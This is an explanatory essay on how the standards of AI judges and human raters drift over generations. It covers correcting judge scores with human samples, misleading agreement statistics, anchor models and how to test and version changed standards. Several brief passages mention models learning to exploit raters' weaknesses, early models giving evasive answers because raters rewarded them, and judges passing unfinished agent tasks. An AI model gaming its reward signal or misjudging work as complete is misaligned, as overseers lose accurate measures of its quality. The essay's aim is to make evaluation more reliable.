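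The limit is useful only if δ is small. In one of Taori and Hashimoto's examples, a dataset contains photos of female health workers, two-thirds labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the likelier label calls every new photo "nurse", which makes δ one-third. With a fifth of the labels from people, the limit on bias is then more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A model that assigns labels at random in the original proportions adds no bias. Taori and Hashimoto also found that retraining an image classifier on newer data improved its accuracy while its bias grew, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

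The proof assumes that the mix of items stays the same and that people's labels always follow the original standard. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI evaluators, since the outputs being judged improve and human raters' thresholds can move.

In experiments on mixed data, models' performance has been more stable than their judgments. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models kept their performance over one to three rounds when 10% to 20% of the data was synthetic. Ho and colleagues trained AI reviewers whose judgments changed considerably in a single round, even though two-thirds of the training reviews were official.

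That result also conflicts with the simple model, in which the previous evaluator's influence is proportional to its share of the labels. A set in which a third of the reviews were synthetic should have had about a third of the effect of a fully synthetic set, but it affected the ratings at least as much, although chance may explain part of this. Until someone tests more mixtures over more generations, b/a is more useful as evidence that some drift will remain than for calculating how much.

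### Correcting AI scores with a small human sample

People cannot score every output, but a small human sample can correct the average of a large set of AI scores. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method, called prediction-powered inference, in *Science*, in 2023. The AI judge scores a large set of outputs, and both the judge and people score a small random sample of the same kind:

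corrected average = judge's average on the large set + (people's average − judge's average on the sample).

As an invented example, suppose an AI judge passes 72% of 10,000 outputs. The developer has people score another 400.

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 232 | 48 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 108 |

In the sample, people pass 244 outputs (61%) and the judge passes 280 (70%). The judge is too lenient by 9 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 72% − 9 = 63%.

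The 95% margin of error is about 3.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the 400 human scores alone. The developer would need about 630 human scores to match that precision without the judge. The gain depends on how often the judge and people agree. If they disagreed on a quarter of the sample instead of 15%, the human scores alone would be slightly more precise.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search results, where people judge single documents but the final score is for a whole query. It corrects for the AI judges' bias instead of trying to build a better judge. The corrected estimate has no systematic error relative to the human scores, and each additional AI score makes it more precise.

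Another approach uses the judge's two error rates. In the example, the judge passes 95.1% of the outputs that people pass and 30.8% of those that people fail. If p is the true pass rate, then 0.951p + 0.308(1 − p) = 0.72, so p is 64%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches and works out conditions under which prediction-powered inference is more precise.

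The human sample has to come from current outputs. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the next model's outputs. A developer who reused the old correction of 9 points would report 71%, an improvement of 8 points. If a new sample showed that the judge was now 15 points too lenient, the correct figure would be 65%, an improvement of only 2 points.

The size of the correction therefore also measures drift. A change from 9 points to 15 means the judge has become more lenient relative to people. This could be because the judge changed, because the human raters changed, or because the new model's faults are harder for the judge to detect. Having current raters and the new judge rescore some old outputs would help distinguish between these explanations.

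Prediction-powered inference corrects averages but leaves individual verdicts unchanged. If the developer trains the next judge on the 10,000 uncorrected verdicts, that judge will learn the leniency even though the published pass rate is right.

### When the systems contain the judges

An AI judge may agree with people about old systems and still mislead developers about new ones. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz (2026) argues that this will happen as developers build AI judges into the systems that similar judges later grade. Her examples are search engines and systems that look up documents before answering.

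1. Researchers compare an AI judge with people on a collection of existing systems, find high agreement and recommend the judge.
2. Developers use the same kind of judge inside new systems, for instance to rank documents or filter training data. People confirm that many of these systems are better.
3. The judge now grades systems that have already selected their outputs by its own criteria. Their scores partly measure access to the judge's preferences.
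4. Companies and researchers may then choose a system that scores well but is worse for users.

Dietz compares this to defining relevant documents as the top 20 results of one search method. That method would get a perfect score regardless of its quality.

She concludes that a measurement of how well a judge agrees with people is no longer valid once the systems change. Human scores for old outputs can't make it valid again, because the systems that produced those outputs did not contain the judge. She asks for fresh human judgments of current systems in every evaluation cycle. She also asks for human-made material that a model could not have produced, such as lists of the facts a good answer must contain, though she acknowledges that such material is becoming harder for people to write.

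Frozen items are still useful because they can reveal drift, although they cannot rule it out. If a new judge scores the old items differently, the judge has changed, regardless of any change in the systems being evaluated. If it scores them the same, it may still misjudge outputs that earlier systems never produced.

Dietz also argues that developers cannot build human judgment into a system as a reusable component, as they can with an AI judge, but this is only partly true because a reward model trained on human labels is a reusable copy of human preferences. Models trained on it can learn to exploit the raters' weaknesses. Anthropic's early models learned to give evasive answers partly because crowdworkers had rewarded such answers. Fresh human judgments keep an AI judge's own preferences out of the grading, but developers still have to check whether people are rewarding the right things.

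Her paper presents an argument and cites experiments on parts of it, but does not follow a field through a full cycle. To test one part, she proposes measuring whether a judge gets worse at telling good systems from the best as more of those systems use judges as components.

### Why high agreement can mislead

Benchmark developers often defend an AI judge by showing that it ranks models much as people do. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) checks how far this holds for models of similar quality. It compares AI rankings with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, using Kendall's τ. A τ of 1 means both rankings put every pair of models in the same order, and 0 means they agree on half of the pairs.

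| Benchmark | All pairs of models | Pairs less than 2 points apart on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length | 0.869 | 0.196 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 |

For AlpacaEval, ignoring ties, the two rankings agree on about 93% of all pairs but only 60% of close ones. The improvements researchers report on these benchmarks are also roughly two points.

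Some decline is unavoidable because people also find close models harder to rank, and the human ranking contains random error. But successive versions of a model are often close, so the overall figure is weak evidence of whether a judge can tell which version is better. Xu and colleagues recommend testing judges on pairs with realistic differences. For pass/fail judges, the equivalent would be a reference set with many items near the threshold.

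The choice of statistic can also make a judge look better than it is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges. On MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, the judges matched people's choices 79% to 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance explains only part of this difference, because 85% agreement on two equally common options would still give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the rest is probably due to the percentages leaving out items that people called a tie.

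Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's rank could change greatly between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. A judge can also be consistent without being right. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated a test, yet strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

An agreement rate also hides the direction of disagreements, as in the illustration of ten small steps. The invented judge in the previous example agrees with people on 340 of 400 outputs, or 85%. If its 60 disagreements were split evenly, 30 in each direction, its agreement rate would be the same but it would have no overall bias. Developers should report disagreements in each direction separately. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) similarly recommends comparing labels item by item, because a judge can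 rank systems as people do while disagreeing with them about individual items.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that AI judges may agree with each other because they share a preference for surface features. Giving them rubrics with the same structure can also inflate their agreement.

### Leaks, old items and influenced raters

Reference items become less useful over time. They can leak into training data, and developers can overfit to them by checking against them repeatedly. As models improve, most current outputs may also be better than anything in the set, in which case the set provides little evidence of what the evaluator accepts as good enough.

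Replacing a few items in each cycle helps with all three problems but creates another. If a developer replaces a quarter of the items each time, none of the originals remain after four cycles. Later sets can then be compared with the first only through the sets in between, and small errors in these comparisons can add up like the ten small steps. A developer could avoid this by reserving part of the original set and using it only every few generations.

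New human labels raise a different problem, because the people who write them may have adopted some of the AI's standard. Suppose their labels carry a fraction c of the previous evaluator's drift. In the simple model, the long-run drift is then

b / (a(1 − c)).

In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots, people took on about a fifth of the algorithm's bias. If human labelers take on the same share of the evaluator's drift (c = 0.2), the drift settles at 0.31, compared with 0.25 if they take on none. It settles at 0.50 if they take on half (c = 0.5). If they fully adopted the evaluator's standard, their labels would not correct the drift at all.

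A developer could estimate this influence by randomly assigning some raters to work without AI help and comparing their scores with those of assisted raters on the same outputs. The unaided raters would still be influenced by any AI they use elsewhere. They are also less accurate than an AI rater on some tasks, as in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. Their labels may therefore work better as a check for drift than as training data on difficult questions. Human labels from before AI assistance became common avoid this influence, but they cover only old outputs.

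Good records make all these checks easier. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) proposes that people who use AI judges document the model's version, the date they accessed it and their plans for maintaining or retiring it. It adds that matching a chosen reference is only one aspect of a judge's validity, and that developers should also consider the consequences of using its scores.

### Fixed comparison outputs

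Some benchmarks use one model's answers as a fixed reference, which is easy to confuse with a human reference. Comparing every pair of models is expensive, so an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of the chosen model. Researchers call that model an "anchor", but it doesn't tie the standard to human judgment, because its answers need no human scores and the judge still decides which answer is better.

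In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tested each of 22 models as the single model against which the others are compared, using the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark. Five AI judges also compared every pair of models, giving 866,250 verdicts in total and a full ranking for each judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rankings from single comparison models correlated with the full ranking at τ values between 0.82 and 0.96. Models in the middle of the ranking made the best comparison models, and the strongest and weakest made the worst.

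The strongest model, o3, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not show which of the others was better. When two models were each compared with o3, their results differed on only 45% of prompts for an average pair, versus 61% when they were compared with o3 Mini. To detect that one model beats another 55% of the time, a benchmark needs 617 prompts on which their results differ. That requires about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the reference, or 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than Arena-Hard-v2.0 has.

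The choice of comparison model affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge did. Using several comparison models may help. WildBench averages the results from three. For models less than 2 points apart, Xu and colleagues found a τ of 0.46 for the average and zero or less for each comparison model alone. But this result is based on fewer than 15 pairs, and the method costs three times as much. Xu and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they divided AlpacaEval's usual budget among several comparison models.

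A comparison model also goes out of date. In an invented example using the Bradley–Terry formula, the old comparison model scores 0 and two new models score 3 and 4. The new models beat the old one 95% and 98% of the time, so they look almost equal. Against a newer comparison model that scores 2, their win rates are 73% and 88%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that developers must keep choosing a comparison model suited to the models they are testing. Each new comparison model changes every win rate, even if the judge and the tested models stay the same. In the example, the first model appears to fall from 95% to 73%. Developers can measure the difference between the two scales by running the old and new comparison models side by side for one cycle, much as exam agencies repeat some questions from the previous year.

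## When is a changed standard an improvement?

Fixed references can show that a standard has changed, but not whether the new standard is worse than the old one. People often find out what they want from outputs only by looking at them, so a rule against all change would also prevent them from learning.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine industry practitioners who used EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks of a language model's outputs. In the default task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets. A model suggested criteria, and the practitioners edited them and marked outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then selected the checks that best matched their marks. The practitioners thought aloud as they worked, for up to 40 minutes.

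The nine practitioners needed criteria to mark the outputs, but had to mark some outputs to find out what their criteria were. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two practitioners had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. One of them twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

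Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". The term covers more than standard drift as defined here, because the practitioners often noticed the change and chose it. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, and compare the process to how courts keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. But the sessions were too short to test whether the criteria would have settled.

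### Discovery or overfitting?

The two practitioners who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have discovered that it was stricter than the task required, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do, and their verdicts would be the same in either case.

Criteria revised after reading a set of answers may fit only those answers. In their study of criteria for answers about nutrition and mathematics teaching, Szymanski and colleagues compare this problem to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. After reading an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a rule against them, which she could base on what she already knew about nutrition. She also added a rule that recommendations should have a bulleted list of foods beneath them, which may only reflect the layout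 of the answers she had just read.

A developer could test for overfitting by having people apply their new criteria to a different model's outputs and asking whether they still agree with the results. Neither study did this. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a later scoring tool, adds that for scoring, criteria discovered from examples must also combine into rules that give a sensible score to every input, including inputs nobody anticipated.

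### Should a standard learn from cases?

For someone who wants to measure progress, any unplanned change to the standard is a problem, even a sensible one. Suppose that 60 of 100 outputs contain only proper nouns and 85 contain mostly proper nouns. Relaxing the rule from "only" to "mostly" raises the pass rate from 60% to 85% without any change in the outputs. For this purpose, the first standard has to stay constant but doesn't have to be right. That is a reason to write criteria before anyone sees an output. Szymanski and colleagues recommend this for experts, and educators have long recommended it for grading rubrics.

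A competing view is that standards should be revised in light of particular cases. Its best-known form is reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls proposed for ethics and Norman Daniels developed further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments. For instance, a rater may believe that good answers are complete, yet prefer a two-line answer to a two-page one when the question is simple. She can change her principle to "complete enough for the question", or decide that she was impatient and change her judgment. She continues until her principles and judgments agree.

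Rawls held that the people whose judgments enter this process should be well informed, calm and without a stake in the result. They should also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, not just make their first opinions consistent. A rater rushing through a queue of outputs barely meets these conditions.

Critics of reflective equilibrium object that a person's principles and judgments can fit together perfectly and still be wrong. The same person may also reach a different equilibrium later, even if the facts have not changed. The result can also depend on the order in which people consider cases, and one study found this effect even among professional philosophers. Defenders reply that the method can make a belief better justified without guaranteeing that it is true. A new AI evaluator's standard could therefore fit all of its verdicts and still be worse than the old standard.

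A third view is that people's judgments do not reflect a fixed standard. Shankar and colleagues ask whether it is misleading to speak of "ground truth" labels that developers merely have to elicit. If there is no such truth, evaluators can only choose a standard that serves their purposes better or worse, since there is no right one to discover or lose.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, 63 researchers rated the same human-written idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Individual ratings were so variable that only a change of more than 4.4 points on the ten-point scale would clearly exceed noise. The researchers appeared to become more lenient, but this could be due to chance. The weight they gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable, which suggests that their priorities lasted at least a few weeks even though their scores were unreliable.

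Which view fits best depends on the quality being judged. The third is more plausible for tone than for factual accuracy. Levari and colleagues similarly thought that the threshold for calling a banana ripe may reasonably change, while the threshold for identifying a tumour should not.

### Concept creep as progress and as loss

People can agree that a standard has widened and still disagree about whether this is an improvement. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual expansion of concepts of harm, such as abuse, bullying, prejudice and trauma. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful one. It later came to include adults at work, online intimidation and shunning, as well as less extreme behavior, such as unintentional or one-time acts.

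Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, see both benefits and costs in broader concepts of harm. Calling neglect a form of abuse identifies it as something that needs a remedy, but broad concepts may trivialise severe harm and make people over-sensitive to minor harm. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two common accounts of the growing attention to harm. One, often associated with the political left, treats it as an expansion of moral concern, and the other, often associated with the right, as a sign of fragility. Haslam emphasised the benefits in a 2022 interview with the New Statesman, saying that a sensitive definition reveals distress and misbehaviour that people used to tolerate.

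Evidence about consequences doesn't settle the dispute. Haslam and colleagues report that people with broader concepts of mental disorder have more favourable attitudes to seeking help. This benefits those who need treatment but could harm others by leading to unnecessary treatment. In another experiment, people led to adopt a broader concept of trauma were more likely to have lasting psychological effects after watching a disturbing video.

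Kitsik (2025) argues in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* that wider concepts do little to help or harm communication, because speakers can always add detail. On this account, disputes over widening a concept are often about which problems should get a community's attention, time and money. People's political views also influence which concepts they want to widen. Progressives may welcome a broader concept of "safety" but object to a broader concept of "censorship", while conservatives may do the reverse. Evaluators may likewise approve of a wider category more because of their priorities than because they have discovered something about the outputs.

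### Five tests for a changed standard

Five tests can help a developer decide whether to adopt a change, although a bad change can pass any one of them and a good change can fail some.

The first is whether anyone can give a reason for the change beyond the new verdicts themselves. "Longer answers are better because raters now prefer them" gives no such reason. Daniels similarly required that background theories in reflective equilibrium have support of their own and not just restate the judgments they are meant to justify. The main objection is that a language model can write a persuasive case for almost any change. Palta and colleagues found that such arguments moved people's ratings even on common-sense questions. A change can also be right before anyone can explain it. A practitioner in Shankar and colleagues' study said of one criterion that "it's hard to know until you see it".

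The second test is whether earlier evaluators accept the change when given the reasons for it. The developer should ask the first generation about the whole change, because each generation might accept a small step while the first would reject the total. The strongest objection to this test is that people influenced by the drift will endorse it. Raters who have worked with an AI assistant for a year may sincerely prefer what it taught them to prefer, and Glickman and Sharot's participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. A developer can instead ask people who never used the assistant, or run a frozen copy of the old evaluator. To check whether the old evaluator is too easily persuaded, the developer can give it an equally careful argument for the opposite change. If it accepts both, its agreement is weak evidence that the change is an improvement. Its refusal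 isn't decisive either, since the original standard may have been mistaken.

The third test is whether separate chains of evaluators reach the same change independently. However, chains that share a prior tend to converge on that prior whether or not it is right. As an invented example, suppose a change is equally likely to be good or bad before any evidence. An independent chain adopts a good change 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. In the last column, there is also a 30% chance that a shared bias leads every chain to adopt the change regardless of its merit.

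| Chains that all adopt the change | Probability that it is good, independent chains | Probability that it is good, possible shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 66% |
| 3 | 98% | 68% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 56% |

If the chains may share a bias, full agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence that a change is an improvement than full agreement among three. Ten independent chains would rarely all adopt even a good change, so a shared bias becomes the more likely explanation. Adding chains therefore helps only if they differ in their base models and training data. The chains should also judge different outputs, because Szymanski and colleagues found that experts, users and models wrote more similar criteria after seeing the same answers.

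The fourth test is whether the new standard predicts something outside the evaluation better than the old one did. For example, code that meets a better review standard should fail less often in use. This test deserves the most weight where it is available, because evaluators can't pass it just by agreeing with each other. The objection is that choosing the outcome is also a value judgment. With concept creep, a researcher who measured willingness to seek help could reach a different conclusion from one who measured distress after a video. Some qualities, such as the beauty of a poem, may have no suitable outcome to measure.

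The last test is whether the developer can reverse the change. This requires the old labels, instructions and evaluators, and a trial that restores the old standard. Reversibility is better understood as a safeguard that lets a developer try a change before the other evidence is complete. It doesn't show that the change is good, since a harmful change may be easy to undo, and a good one may be hard to undo because people who have learned to spot a real flaw may be unable to ignore it again. Restoring an old evaluator also doesn't retrain the models that learned from the new one.

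### Longer, more formatted answers

Suppose raters come to prefer answers with more headings, bullet points and words. Szymanski and colleagues' results are relevant to the formatting part of this change. The table shows how many visual formatting criteria each person wrote on average before seeing any answers, and how many they added or revised afterwards.

| Group | Before seeing answers | After seeing answers |
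|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 0 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics teachers | 0 | 1.8 |
| Nutrition users | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics users | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary users wanted clear formatting from the start, so their preference didn't come only from seeing the answers. The experts began to ask for it only after seeing formatted answers. Each group had only five people, and the study didn't test whether people preferred longer answers.

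A reasonable argument for formatting is that it helps readers find information. The users' original criteria suggest that some earlier evaluators would accept this argument. Agreement between AI judges would add little support, because many of them already favour length and other surface features. The best test would be to give readers the same content in different layouts and measure how quickly and accurately they can use it.

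Length needs a separate test, in which some answers are lengthened with useful facts and others only with padding. If raters also prefer the padded answers, their standard has got worse, even if the formatting is an improvement. The developer could then keep the preference for formatting and correct for length. Without these tests, the fact that raters like the answers more is not a good reason to adopt the whole change.

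### Unsupported confidence

Suppose raters start to mark down answers that sound certain but give too little support for their claims. This change is easy to explain, because readers rely more on confident answers and so need to know when the evidence is weak. Earlier raters might well accept the change once they saw confident answers that turned out to be false.

If separate chains of AI judges all became stricter about unsupported claims, their agreement might be more informative than it was for formatting. AI judges can share a bias towards leniency. Judges of computer-use agents, for example, tend to accept unfinished tasks as successes. That bias could not easily explain why the judges became stricter, but another shared bias might, such as a preference for cautious wording.

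Unlike formatting, unsupported confidence can often be checked against the facts. Suppose raters judge 200 confident answers, and fact-checkers later find that 60 of them (30%) are wrong. All 200 pass under the old standard, while 80 fail under the new one for lack of support.

| What raters penalise | Wrong among the 80 that fail | Wrong among the 120 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Weak support | 48 (60%) | 12 (10%) |
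| Confident tone alone | 24 (30%) | 36 (30%) |

In the first row, the new standard separates reliable answers from unreliable ones, which is strong evidence of improvement. In the second, it rejects answers, but the remaining ones are no more reliable. The developer should also include confident answers backed by good evidence. If raters mark those down too, they have begun to penalise confidence itself, and models trained on their ratings may learn to hedge everything.

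If the change passed this test, it would be better justified than a general preference for long, formatted answers. It could still go too far in later generations, so the developer would need to repeat the test with them.

### Versioned standards

Developers can keep track of changes to a standard by giving each version a number and attaching that number to every score. When they adopt a new version, they can apply both the old and new versions to the same outputs for a time. The figures in this invented example are pass rates.

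| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 58% |
| New model | 78% | 71% |

The new model scores 8 points higher than the old one on the old standard and 13 points higher on the new standard. A developer who switched standards without an overlap would see almost no progress, because they would compare the old model's 70% on the old standard with the new model's 71% on the new one.

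Researchers in psychiatry have made a similar comparison by diagnosing the same people using successive editions of the DSM, the main American diagnostic manual. According to Haslam and colleagues, a meta-analysis of these studies found no general loosening of the criteria between the third edition in 1980 and the fifth in 2013, contrary to what many critics believed. Some diagnoses had widened, however, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Such comparisons cannot show whether those diagnoses should have widened, but people can use them to identify which changes to debate. They also cover only the written criteria, not how loosely doctors apply them.

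The recorded version of an AI judge has to include its instructions as well as its model. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests ways to tell whether a change in scores comes from the judge or from the system it grades. In one condition, the researchers kept the same model and the same 0-to-4 scale but made the instructions stricter by requiring the judge to choose the lower score when it was undecided between two adjacent ones. A developer who recorded only the model's name would miss this change. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend that people who introduce new criteria also explain how they validated them.

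Keeping versions of a standard works less well for human raters, because people who have changed their minds may find it hard to apply their old standard. The practitioner who marked outputs as bad only for consistency was trying to do so. It would be clearer to finish the batch under the old rule, record the objection, and then regrade the same outputs under the new rule. Shankar and colleagues note that teachers already revise their rubrics and regrade earlier work when they discover common errors. Regrading takes time, so developers may prefer to collect several proposed changes and test them together, unless one concerns a serious harm.

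Waiting to change a mistaken standard prolongs its errors. Anthropic's early crowdworkers, for example, rewarded evasive answers. If the company had frozen that standard, every later evaluator would have had to copy the mistake. A frozen reference would also make a better evaluator look worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference labels wrongly favour evasion. An evaluator that copies every label agrees with the reference 100% of the time, while one that judges every item correctly agrees only 95% of the time. A developer who selects the evaluator with the highest agreement would choose the wrong one. The original labels should stay on record for comparison, while a new version corrects the 50 mistakes and gives the reason for each correction.
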